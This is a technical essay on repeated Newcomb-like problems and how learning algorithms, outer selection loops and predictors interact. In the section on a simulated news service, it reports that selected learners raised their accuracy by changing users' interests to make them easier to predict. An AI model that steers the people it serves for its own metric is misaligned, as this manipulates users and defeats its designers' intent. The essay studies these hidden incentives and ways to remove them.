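The agent can do this only because the whole record changes slowly. A predictor that copies the last choice would leave the box empty after every round of two-boxing, so an alternating agent would find it full only half the time. Strict alternation also fails against an exponential average with α = 0.2, because the forecast drops to 0.44 after each round of two-boxing. The agent can repeat the sequence one, one, both, one, both. The forecast then settles into a cycle between 0.51 and 0.69, the box is always full, and the average reward is M + 0.4K. At lower update rates, the agent can get closer to taking both boxes half the time. It can't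 take both more often than that without sometimes finding the box empty, because the average forecast equals the share of one-boxing in the long run.

A better program would detect a fixed pattern. If it kept separate counts for rounds that follow one-boxing and rounds that follow two-boxing, it would soon predict an alternating agent perfectly and leave the box empty whenever the agent was about to take both. The agent can avoid this by randomising. If it takes one box with probability 0.51, independently in every round, no predictor that relies on its past choices can do better than always predicting one-boxing, which is right 51% of the time.

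A fair coin would not work against the whole-record rule, because one-boxing would trail two-boxing in the record for long stretches. Even an agent that one-boxes 51% of the time, starting with no record, finds about 1,200 empty boxes on average before one-boxing takes a permanent lead. If it first takes one box for 100 rounds, the average falls to about 22. These losses matter most with the standard prizes, where one empty box cancels the gain from about 2,000 rounds of randomising.

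### Predictors with a no-regret guarantee

The one-half rule is an example of "follow the leader", a learning method that always picks the option with the best record so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that an opponent can make any method that doesn't randomise, including this one, wrong in every round. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would do this by taking both boxes whenever the program was about to fill the box and one box whenever it was about to leave it empty. This would earn the agent only (M + K)/2 on average, so an agent that cares about money has no reason to do it.

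Regret is the difference between the score of the best fixed action in hindsight and the learner's score. A no-regret learner keeps its average regret close to zero in the long run against any sequence of events. One such method, exponential weights, gives each option a weight that grows with its past success and picks an option at random in proportion to the weights. With two possible forecasts, Hartline's bound limits its expected average regret after 10,000 rounds to 1.7 percentage points. This is a weak guarantee for a predictor because it only compares the predictor with a constant forecast. If the agent takes one box in half the rounds, either constant forecast is right half the time, and a no-regret predictor may do no better.

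Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out how much another player, the optimiser, can earn against a no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is the optimiser's payoff from its best commitment, which may be random. Against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value per round in a long enough game, provided none of the learner's options is dominated. It does so by slightly changing its best commitment so that the desired response is strictly better for the learner. For an agent facing a predictor that scores only accuracy, the Stackelberg value is M + K/2, and the slight change is to take one box a little more than half the time.

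Proportional filling gives the agent no such opportunity, because a program that uses it isn't a no-regret learner when regret is measured by correct forecasts. If the agent randomises but favours one-boxing, the program is right less often than if it always forecast one-boxing, but proportional filling gives the agent a reason not to randomise.

Deng and colleagues also proved that an optimiser can't get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner has only two options. Their proof uses a stricter measure called swap regret. A learner has no swap regret if it couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another. A predictor with two options could have replaced "empty" with "fill", replaced "fill" with "empty", or exchanged the two everywhere. The regret for the exchange is the sum of the regrets for the two single replacements. Ordinary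 no-regret learning keeps both of those regrets small, so their sum is small too.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can average at most about M + K/2 per round. Among the rounds in which the predictor fills the box, the agent must have taken one box at least about half the time, or the predictor would have done better to leave those boxes empty. The agent's average over these rounds is therefore at most about that amount, and in the other rounds it gets at most K, which is less.

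With three options, a learner can lose more. Deng and colleagues give an example for mean-based learners, which nearly always pick the option with the highest total payoff so far. The learner can play Left, Mid or Right, and the optimiser plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Top gives Left a slight lead and Mid a large deficit. Bottom soon erases Left's lead. Mid is then the best response, but its total is still so low that the learner plays Right almost to the end. The optimiser averages about 1 per round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. Hartline notes that a learner without swap regret avoids this, because once it switches to Right it judges Right on the rounds since the switch and soon sees that Mid is better. The two-option theorem would not protect a Newcomb predictor with a third option, such as filling the box with half the prize, though not every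 three-option game can be exploited this way.

### How hard it is to plan the exploitation

An optimiser that knows exactly how a learner works may still be unable to compute the best way to exploit it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved this for a broad class of mean-based learners in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sequence of actions whose average payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best possible. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman had already shown this for one type of learner, exponential weights, when the optimiser can't randomise. The new result holds even if the optimiser may randomise in every round.

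The proof turns a hard graph problem, finding a large set of points with no two joined by a line, into a game. For each point, the optimiser has one action that prepares a reward and another that collects it, and preparing two joined points sets off an "alarm" that interferes with collecting. A plan that earns a high reward therefore reveals a large set of unconnected points. Planning is much easier in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The optimiser can make its best response to the learner's current behaviour in each round, and it falls short of the best possible total by at most the learner's regret.

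Although Newcomb's problem isn't zero-sum, the hardness result doesn't apply to a predictor with two forecasts, because the proof uses games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Against the whole-record rule, the agent only has to track how far one-boxing is ahead of two-boxing. If it doesn't know the threshold at which the program fills the box, it can two-box gradually more often until it finds the box empty. In general, discovering a learner's weaknesses through play can take much longer. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, cite a result that getting close to the Stackelberg value can take exponentially many rounds against mean-based learners that forget slowly.

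### What happens to the reliable predictor

Newcomb's problem assumes a predictor that is nearly always right, and the usual argument for one-boxing depends on that accuracy. An agent that exploits the one-half rule makes the predictor unreliable. The predictor is right every time the agent takes one box and wrong every time it takes both, which violates Neal's requirement that the stated accuracy hold separately for each choice. The box is full whatever the agent does in the current round, so for that round alone EDT and CDT both favour taking both boxes. The agent takes one box about half the time only to keep its record good enough for the predictor to continue filling the box.

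A predictor that copies the agent's last choice, or fills the box in proportion to its forecast, stays accurate if the agent is patient enough to take one box every time. Its accuracy then depends on the prizes, the agent's discount factor and the filling rule. If a programmer has tested the one-half rule only on agents with fixed habits, its accuracy may fall to about 50% once an agent learns how the program fills the box.

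## Learning algorithms rewarded only for the current round

A causal decision theorist with γ = 0 takes both boxes every time, because it gives later rounds no weight. Setting γ to 0 in a learning algorithm, however, does not reliably turn the repeated problem back into the single-round one. When Krueger and colleagues tested algorithms with this setting in 2020, some learned to take the immediate gain, as intended, but others settled on the choice that increases reward only in the next round.

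### A prisoner's dilemma against the previous move

In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its opponent's move is always the agent's own previous action. The agent can't see that action. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gives 0.5 more reward in either row, but it puts the agent in the worse row next time. Adding 1 to every entry gives Newcomb's problem with a predictor that copies the agent's last choice, where M = 1 and K = 0.5. Cooperating is one-boxing, defecting is two-boxing, and r is 0.5, as in the examples with prizes of $10 and $5.

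Always cooperating earns an average of 0 per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues say a learner with γ = 0 fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and the test checks whether the incentive to cooperate stays hidden.

A second test uses prediction instead of reward. A program predicts two random numbers, each with mean 0, and its loss is the squared error. If its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be 0 in the next round. The best prediction for the current round is 0 for both. Raising the second prediction to just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss now and reduces the expected loss in the next round by σ², the variance of the first number. This is the copying rule again, with K = 0.25 and M = σ².

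### Why the simplest learners defect

The basic learner in the prisoner's dilemma test has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. After each action, REINFORCE makes that action more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the reward's size.

Let x be the current probability of cooperating. The learner draws its action at random with this probability, so x screens off the present choice from the previous one. Both actions therefore face the same mix of rows, and the average update to the learner's tendency to cooperate is proportional to

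x(1−x) × (reward for cooperating − reward for defecting) = −0.5x(1−x)

This is negative for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so learning pushes towards defection however cooperative the agent has been. In the experiments, the basic learners almost never responded to the hidden incentive in either test. They are a counterexample to a claim on a discussion forum that any reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem because one-boxing earns more money. Always cooperating does earn more, but a policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 never credits an action with the next round's reward.

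A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that standard reinforcement learning tends towards CDT because random draws break the correlation between actions and the environment. The commenter adds that this explanation fails if the draws aren't independent. For example, if a faulty random-number generator gave the learner the same number in two consecutive rounds, the learner would almost always repeat its action. In the second round, cooperating would then score 0 and defecting −0.5, so the average update would be +0.5x(1−x), equally strong and in the opposite direction.

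Many algorithms subtract a baseline, a typical reward, before each update, so that only better-than-usual results count as successes. The same commenter suggests that without a baseline, a policy might get credit for the favourable conditions that go with it, which could also favour cooperation. For the basic learner here, this can happen only by luck in a particular run, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update at −0.5x(1−x) and only reduces the noise.

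### Selection by an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then put the same learners inside population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of T rounds, PBT overwrites the worst-scoring fifth of the population with copies from the best-scoring fifth. It copies what a learner has learned and its learning rate, the only setting here, then changes the learning rate slightly at random. The learners still had γ = 0, and PBT scored each of them only on its reward in the last round of the interval.

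Many of these populations cooperated. The effect was stronger in large populations, of up to 1,000 learners, and with short intervals. Krueger and colleagues had expected both patterns, because a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner that does well, and a short interval gives PBT more chances to copy it. The prediction test gave similar results, with large populations often accepting a worse prediction now for an easier one later.

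It may seem odd that a score for one round can favour cooperation. But PBT compares whole learners, and a learner's previous action came from nearly the same policy as its current one. If it cooperates with a steady probability x, its expected score is

x − 0.5x − 0.5 = 0.5x − 0.5

The first term is the gain from probably having cooperated last time, and the second is the reward lost by cooperating now. The score rises by half a point for each point of x. But the inner learner in effect treats the previous action as fixed, and in that case the expected reward falls by half a point for each point of x. The two loops therefore push x in opposite directions, and the result depends on how strongly and how often each one acts.

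Krueger and colleagues work through an example with five agents, an interval of one round and no inner learning. All five cooperate and score 0. One then switches to defecting and scores 0.5, because its previous action was cooperative, and PBT copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy scores 0.5 for the same reason, while the original defector falls to −0.5. If the example continues by the same rule, each defector scores 0.5 for only one round, and soon both score −0.5 against the cooperators' 0, so PBT replaces them with cooperators.

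### A longer horizon

Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations for PBT's effect. The outer loop may evaluate learners over a longer period than the learners optimize over, or it may respond to the correlation between a learner's present policy and its previous action. To separate these explanations, they looked for one algorithm with only the first property and another with only the second.

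For the first, they replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the policy to increase the total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. A short calculation shows why one round isn't enough. Over an interval of T rounds, a policy of always cooperating costs 0.5 in every round compared with always defecting, and it gains 1 in every round after the first. The net gain within the interval is

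(T − 1) − 0.5T = 0.5T − 1

which is −0.5 for one round, zero for two and positive for any longer interval. With the standard Newcomb prizes, two rounds would already be enough.

An outer loop of this kind uses the causal channel. Cooperating early in the interval improves a later reward in the same interval, and the outer loop counts that reward even though the inner learner has γ = 0, so the combined system effectively has a horizon of T rounds. A programmer who checked only the inner learner's discount factor would miss this.

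Population-based training (PBT) can't work in the same way when T = 1, because the score then covers only one round. Krueger and colleagues therefore thought correlation also had to play a part.

They also studied outer-loop selection in a simulated news service. A program predicted which type of article each user would click and chose the top article accordingly. Showing a user an article made that user's type more interested in its topic, and types of user who liked what they saw came back more often. The program could therefore raise its accuracy by learning about its users or by making them easier to predict. With 20 learners and an interval of ten steps, PBT improved accuracy faster than ordinary training did and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, and below that level PBT caused less change than ordinary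 training.

The simulation is crude, and its designers built in the influence on users, but it shows that the effect isn't confined to a game with two actions and one hidden variable. They didn't specify a particular sacrifice in the news service that would pay off later, and selection still favoured learners that changed their own inputs.

### Correlation without a longer horizon

The algorithm with only the second property was Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. A Q-learner estimates how good each action is, in this case by averaging all the rewards that had followed that action. The learner took the action with the higher estimate in 90% of rounds and picked at random in the other 10%, so that it could notice if the other action had become better. It therefore cooperated 95% of the time while its estimates favoured cooperation, and 5% of the time while they favoured defection.

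In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot in the main text, the learner kept cooperating in about 80–90% of rounds. This behaviour also persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds.

We can see why by averaging the reward for each action, first within each kind of period and then over a record made up equally of both.

| | Average after cooperating | Average after defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
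| Cooperating period (95% cooperation) | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defecting period (5% cooperation) | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both periods together | −0.095 | −0.405 |

Within each period defecting is better by 0.5. In the combined record cooperating is better by 0.31, because most of the cooperative actions come from the good period and most of the defections from the bad one:

cooperating: 0.95 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × (−0.95) = −0.095

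defecting: 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × (−0.45) = −0.405

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. An agent that cannot see its record must base its evidential calculation on the combined data. There, the previous action was cooperative in 90.5% of the rounds in which the learner cooperates and in 9.5% of those in which it defects. The difference of 0.81 exceeds r, so EDT favours one-boxing.

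REINFORCE avoids the reversal because it uses each reward once, to adjust the policy that has just produced it, whereas the Q-learner averages rewards from earlier policies with new ones. A Q-learner that recorded which kind of period it was in would assign defecting the higher value in both.

### Why some runs cooperate and others don't

Repeating the calculation for other mixtures roughly explains how the runs develop. Cooperating has the higher average when cooperating periods make up between about 6% and 94% of the record. Above 94%, occasional defections against a cooperative past have raised defection's average enough that the learner switches to it. Repeated defection then brings poor rewards, which lower that average until the learner goes back to cooperating. The learner should therefore hover near 94%, which corresponds to cooperating in about 89% of rounds. Below 6%, defection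 also has the higher average, but defecting reduces the share of cooperating periods even more, so the learner never goes back to cooperating.

This account ignores the few rounds just after each switch, when the previous action doesn't match the new policy, but it still comes close to the data. In the cooperating runs, Krueger and colleagues report that both estimates stayed near −0.07. If both actions average −0.07, the average over all rounds is also −0.07. An agent that cooperates in a share m of rounds averages 0.5m − 0.5, so the learner must have cooperated about 86% of the time. For runs that ended in defection, the values predicted from the table are −0.95 and −0.45, and the reported values are about −0.92 and −0.45.

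However, cooperation won out in only 10 of a larger set of 30 runs, which included the five in the main text. In all 30, the experimenters gave the learner one invented memory of defecting and scoring −0.5, and set the first round as if the learner had just cooperated. Without such a start, the Q-learner always ended up defecting. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning with γ = 0 can settle into one-boxing, but gives little reason to expect this from an ordinary starting point.

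Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses the more familiar case of two separate learners playing each other. He proves that play always converges to one of two states for a wide class of algorithms that includes Q-learning. He also proves that whether the players learn to cooperate or defect depends on both the learning rate and the payoffs, so here too the payoffs alone are not enough to predict what a Q-learner will do.

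### The same learners and a policy-reading predictor

The cycle persists even when the predictor reads the agent's policy instead of its previous action. Bell and colleagues study such a predictor, with proportional filling and prizes of 10 and 5, facing learners that estimate the value of each action, as Q-learning does. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. Their main result is that a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if it explores forever, but less and less often, and its estimates become accurate. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, because the second box adds 5 for any fixed policy.

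The theorem doesn't require the learner to converge. Bell and colleagues also give conditions that an agent's long-run action frequencies must meet if its policy never settles, and these allow an agent to take one box in almost every round. When such an agent explores by taking both boxes, it earns about 15, so its estimate for two-boxing rises above the 10 it earns from one-boxing. It then takes both boxes deliberately, earns about 5 each time, and soon returns to one-boxing. The same cycle kept Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperating. A learner that stops exploring early can also get stuck on one-boxing because it never finds out how much it would have earned by taking both boxes.

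Learners that assign a value to each policy instead of each action avoid the problem. Bell and colleagues note that these learners usually end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility. Aryal and colleagues cite the difficulties of action-value learners as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. PBT does something similar by scoring and copying whole learners.

### What a one-boxing learner has learned

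In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) considers an agent that follows the law of effect from psychology. In each Newcomb-like problem, it takes the action that high rewards have followed in similar problems. He shows that this amounts to evidential decision theory (EDT). The Q-learner with γ = 0 applies the rule almost literally, ignoring whether the action produced the reward or merely tended to occur alongside it.

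A learner may come to take one box 90% of the time against a copying predictor for either of two reasons. An outer loop may have rewarded it for the real effect of its choices on later boxes, which a patient causal decision theorist would also take into account. Or it may have averaged over its own changing habits and treated one-boxing as a sign of a full box. Both can produce the same choices, so we can't infer the learner's decision theory from them. We can't infer it from two-boxing either, because a policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 two-boxes, as would both a causal agent and an evidential agent that knew its own policy.

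Letting the learner see its previous action would help distinguish the routes to cooperation. The Q-learner would then keep separate averages for the two rows of the reward table, and it would defect because defecting earns 0.5 more in each row. An outer loop that added up rewards over a long interval would still favour cooperation, because always cooperating earns more in total even when the agent can see its last move.

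### Language models

The 2020 experiments used learners with one or two adjustable numbers, except for the small network in the news simulation. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, later published code to replicate parts of them. One of the test's designers has suggested applying it to language models. The first difficulty is telling the model what to maximise. A prompt could describe the rewards, but the result might depend on the wording, and a model might cooperate only because it was imitating forward-looking people in its training text. Fine-tuning the model inside the test with γ = 0 would be more direct, and the designer thought cooperation would be much more worrying in that case.

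What counts as a round is also less clear for fine-tuned language models. Evan R. Murphy and co-authors, who ran an early experiment on such models, expected them to look ahead because fine-tuning works on whole passages instead of only the next word. Setting γ to 0 between passages gives later passages no weight, but training can still reward a word for improving the rest of its own passage.

In a more recent experiment, described on a discussion forum in 2026, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The copy's move takes the place of the prediction. When the model cooperates, it loses one point and the copy gains two, so r is again 0.5. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers and graded each by its average score against the other 15. They then reinforced each answer according to how far its grade was above or below the group's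 average.

In any mixed group, a defector's grade is 17/15, or about 1.13 points, higher than a cooperator's. If all 16 answers are the same, every grade equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Sixteen cooperators earn one point each and sixteen defectors earn nothing, but the grading compares answers only within a group. PBT did compare whole policies, and it often produced cooperation.

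After the training, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions from an existing benchmark, 24 of its answers went from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two went the other way. Kimi reasons in writing before it answers, so training that favours defection also reinforces the causal arguments that lead to it. The researchers chose a set-up that would make the effect easy to observe, with training problems that closely mirror a standard example in decision theory. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be when commercial models are trained.

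## Designs meant to remove the influence of choices on predictions

Setting γ to 0 changes which rewards a learner counts, but each choice still enters the record and affects later boxes. A builder can instead try to remove that effect. For CDT and EDT to disagree again, the discounted influence of a choice on later boxes has to fall below r, or a causal decision theorist will still take one box. EDT will also recommend two boxes unless the choice remains good evidence about the current box, and removing the influence can easily remove that evidence.

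### Freezing the predictor

A forum commenter suggested the simplest design, in which the program stops updating its forecast after the first N rounds. From then on, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

Choices before the freeze can matter a great deal, though. Suppose the program records N rounds, sets its forecast to the share of one-boxing in them, and then fills the box in proportion to that forecast for H more rounds. One recorded choice shifts the chance of a full box by 1/N in each of the H rounds. An agent that knows this and doesn't discount takes one box during recording if

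H/N > r

An agent can earn more overall by one-boxing while its choices are recorded and taking both boxes as soon as recording ends, because the program will still predict one-boxing. With 1,000 recorded rounds and the standard prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, two later rounds are enough to make this profitable. With prizes of $10 and $5, it takes more than 500.

An agent that doesn't know about the freeze will drift away from its forecast if it keeps learning. Suppose half of a group of agents take one box 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each has its own predictor, frozen at the correct figure, and no agent knows which half it belongs to. One-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, with an evidential difference of 0.64. But the agents' choices no longer affect their boxes, so they learn to take both, except in the 5% of rounds in which they experiment with one. The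 difference falls to 0.40 when every agent has moved halfway from its old one-boxing rate to 5%, to 0.19 at nine-tenths of the way, and to 0 once all the agents behave alike. With prizes of $10 and $5, EDT switches to two boxes when the agents have gone just over a quarter of the way. With the standard prizes, it favours one box until the agents behave almost identically.

If the builder freezes the agents too, the correlation lasts and the two theories again lead to different choices. This is a reasonable way to test agents that have finished training, but it can't show what an agent would learn.

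For human participants, Neal's predictor gets its data from other people. It needs to know how often people in each category take one box when they believe they face a predictor of a given accuracy. Neal doesn't trust answers to hypothetical questions, so his "resourceful and unscrupulous" predictor falsely tells a sample of people that it already has that accuracy, and watches what they do. If their choices are too hard to predict, it announces a lower figure to a new sample, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it announces.

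In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A program that predicts the majority choice in each category correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 14% of the larger one, it correctly predicts 77% of each group. The evidential difference is then 0.54, enough for EDT to recommend one box even with prizes of $10 and $5. But if participants know their own category and these percentages, their choice gives no further evidence about the prediction, and both EDT and CDT recommend two boxes.

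### Fitting the predictor to sibling copies

If the agent is software, the builder can collect the data from copies of it. The builder saves the agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and runs a hundred copies with separate random draws. The program sets its forecast to the share of these copies that take one box, and fills the opaque box accordingly. A new copy with no memory of earlier rounds then makes a single choice, which comes too late to affect that box and has no effect on any later one. The same weights produce all the copies' choices, so within the episode the causal graph is the same as in the original single-round problem.

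The theories also disagree if the copy is unsure of its own policy, as they did when the agent's record was hidden. If it thinks its one-boxing rate is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, the evidential difference is again 0.64. Under proportional filling, the number of siblings doesn't affect this difference, because each sibling takes one box at the true rate. If the program instead fills the box when most siblings take one box, the evidential difference rises to 0.76 with three siblings and to 0.80 with a very large number.

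The siblings must face the same situation as the copy that plays for the prize, or their choices will predict its choice poorly. But if a copy can't tell which role it has, CDT may give it a reason to take one box. Neal works this out for a predictor that simulates a human participant's thoughts so well that the simulation can't tell it is one. For someone with an even chance of being the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the real box half the time and costs $1,000 the other half, so CDT favours it by $499,500.

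This assumes that the simulated participant wants the real one to get the money. If it doesn't, Neal says, CDT recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one, as usual. He thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a person, but a builder can easily produce it in a program by rewarding each copy only for its own episode.

A majority vote among such copies also gives them a reason to randomise. If one of three simulations takes both boxes, the majority still predicts one box. Neal finds that with the standard prizes, the best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns 8 cents more on average than always taking one. With prizes of $10 and $5, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.91 and an average of $10.22.

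Training between episodes reopens the causal channel. If the builder updates the weights after each episode and makes the next set of copies from the result, a choice affects later predictions through a longer path:

choice → reward → training update → weights → next siblings' choices → next prediction

In one example, a policy with one adjustable number is trained by REINFORCE with a learning rate of 0.01 and no baseline. The opaque box's prize is $10, the transparent box's is $5, and the agent currently takes one box half the time. If a copy takes one box instead of both, the next generation's probability of one-boxing is about 0.019 higher on average. In each later episode, this adds about 19 cents from the opaque box and loses about 9 cents from the transparent one. A copy that valued its successors' rewards as much as its own would recover the $5 it gave up if the change lasted at least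 54 episodes.

The change wouldn't last, because REINFORCE pushes the policy towards two-boxing on average, as it did against the copying rule. As the policy changes, the siblings take both boxes more often and the program fills fewer boxes. An outer loop that compared whole lines of descent, each with its own siblings and predictor, would favour one-boxing, since a line of one-boxers earns $10 per episode and a line of two-boxers earns $5. To keep choices from influencing predictions, the builder has to discard the results of the episodes, and can then use the design only to measure an existing policy.

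### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent learners from benefiting from their own influence without giving up training. Their method, context swapping, trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to another copy in a fixed rotation after each round. A learner that cooperates still improves the next round in the copy it leaves, but another learner gets the benefit. In Newcomb's problem, each agent's choice would determine whether the box is full for the next agent in that copy. If there are more learners than rounds between the outer loop's updates, no learner returns to a copy before the next update.

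In the prisoner's dilemma and prediction tests described earlier, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. Population-based training (PBT) ranks learners against each other, so a learner that helps the next occupant of its environment raises a rival's score and lowers its rank. Swapping also stopped the Q-learner from settling into cooperation, which it had done in a third of runs without swapping.

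The exception was the setup with ten learners and an interval of one round, where the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this. Chance may have contributed, because PBT in this setup overwrites two of the ten learners after every round, and a learner's score for one round depends partly on what the previous occupant happened to do.

In the simulated news service, swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far PBT changed the users. Its main effect was to hamper learning when there was no PBT. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable there because the copies of the service start with the same users but drift apart, so the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another.

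Their two unit tests also suit the method because a choice affects only the next round. With a slower predictor, some of the influence remains when the learner returns. Suppose ten agents rotate among ten copies of Newcomb's problem, each with a predictor that uses an exponential average with α = 0.01. An agent with γ = 0.9 then returns every ten rounds to a forecast that still reflects its earlier choices. Over all its later visits, this influence makes one-boxing worth 0.0047 of a full box to the agent itself, or about $4,700 with the standard prizes. That is more than the $1,000 the agent gives up by one-boxing, so a causal decision theorist still takes one box. It takes 21 copies to bring the influence below r, and 120 if γ is 0.99.

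Even with enough copies, swapping doesn't guarantee that CDT and EDT will disagree. If the agents are unrelated, an agent's choice is no evidence of what the previous occupant did, and EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. If the agents all have the same policy but are unsure what it is, one-boxing is evidence that the previous occupant also one-boxed and that the box is therefore full. PBT pushes a population toward a shared policy by copying its best learners.

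### A predictor that reads the policy

A policy-reading predictor needs the agent's current probabilities. Bell and colleagues point out that extracting exact probabilities from an agent's source code may not be feasible, but that a program can always estimate them by sampling. Running sibling copies of the agent is one way to do this.

Let q be the policy's probability of taking one box. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the prizes are 10 and 5, and the opaque box is full with probability q. The rewards are:

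| | With probability q | With probability 1 − q | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | 10 | 0 | 10q |
| Both boxes | 15 | 5 | 10q + 5 |

A policy takes one box with probability q and both with probability 1 − q, so its value is

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But raising q, the probability of taking one box, by 0.1 raises the policy's value by 0.5. The predictor fills the opaque box more often, which adds 1, and the agent gives up the transparent box more often, which subtracts 0.5. The policy's value ranges from 5 for always taking both boxes to 10 for always taking one.

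The design stops a single action from influencing the forecast, but the policy still influences it in the same round. A causal decision theorist who chooses an action therefore takes both boxes, but one who chooses a policy before the predictor reads it sets q to 1. EDT also recommends a one-boxing policy. It recommends one-boxing as a single action only if the agent is sufficiently unsure of q, because once q is known, the action gives no further evidence about the forecast. If training updates the policy after each action, the action affects later forecasts, as it does with sibling copies.

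Bell and colleagues take the idea of a ratifiable policy from philosophical decision theory. Ratificationists hold that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects look best to an agent that has made that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. A policy with q above 0 sometimes takes one box even though taking both would earn 5 more, so only q = 0 is ratifiable.

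The same reasoning explains why a value-based learner, such as a Q-learner, can settle only on taking both boxes. Suppose its policy converges to taking one box with probability q, and its estimates become accurate for that policy. The estimates then approach 10q for one box and 10q + 5 for both. Because the gap of 5 doesn't shrink, a learner that explores less and less often ends up taking both boxes almost every time, so q must be 0. The learner then earns 5 when it could have earned 10. It can avoid this outcome only by never settling on a policy, as in the cycle described earlier, or by failing to learn what both boxes would pay. In the second case, the actions the policy actually takes only have to be equally good, which is trivially true of a policy that always takes one box.

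The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. Choosing between the cities by a fair coin is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy isn't ratifiable because an agent who follows it keeps passing up an action that would pay more.

### Retraining and hypothetical choices

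Research on recommender systems and other software that changes its own environment draws a similar distinction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) defines a performatively stable policy as one that is optimal in the environment it brings about, and shows that repeated retraining converges to such a policy under certain conditions. In Newcomb's problem, each retraining would treat the current chance of a full box as fixed, so taking both boxes would come out best. The program would then leave the box empty, the next retraining would give the same result, and the stable policy would earn 5.

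Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look instead for the policy that earns the most once the environment has responded to it. Their algorithm changes the whole policy slightly in opposite directions, tests each version in the environment it produces, and compares the results. At q = 0.5 in Newcomb's problem, it would compare q = 0.55, which earns 7.75, with q = 0.45, which earns 7.25, and move towards one-boxing. If the box's chance of being full were held at 50%, q = 0.55 would earn 7.25 and q = 0.45 would earn 7.75, which is why ordinary retraining moves towards two-boxing. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm finds the best policy if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for randomness outweighs that response.

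A predictor can also respond to what the agent would do in a situation the agent isn't in. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, built environments that do this by simulating the agent. In one, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds, and the agent gains 1 point by pressing it and loses 1 by not pressing it. When there is no button, the program simulates what the agent would do if there were one. The agent loses 1 point if it would press and gains 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that always presses averages −0.5 per round, and one that never presses averages +0.5.

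Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps. Three had average rewards between −0.45 and −0.50, and the best, PPO, averaged −0.24. Pressing the button always brings an immediate reward. The penalty comes in rounds where the agent's actual choice makes no difference, so nothing in its experience connects the penalty with pressing.

### Predicting the action or the probabilities

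A learning theory researcher claimed on a discussion forum that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learner comes to take one box in the iterated problem. Bell and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this claim.

Both could be right about different predictors. Bell and colleagues note that a predictor with a fixed accuracy about the action itself makes the problem an ordinary learning environment. With prizes of 10 and 5 and accuracy c, one-boxing earns 10c on average and two-boxing earns 10(1 − c) + 5. One-boxing is better when c is above 0.75, and an ordinary learner will learn this by trying both actions.

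The two predictors differ most when a habitual one-boxer experiments. Suppose a learner takes one box 95% of the time. Its average rewards are:

| | Predictor reads the probabilities | Predictor forecasts each action perfectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After taking one box | 9.50 | 10 |
| After taking both | 14.50 | 5 |

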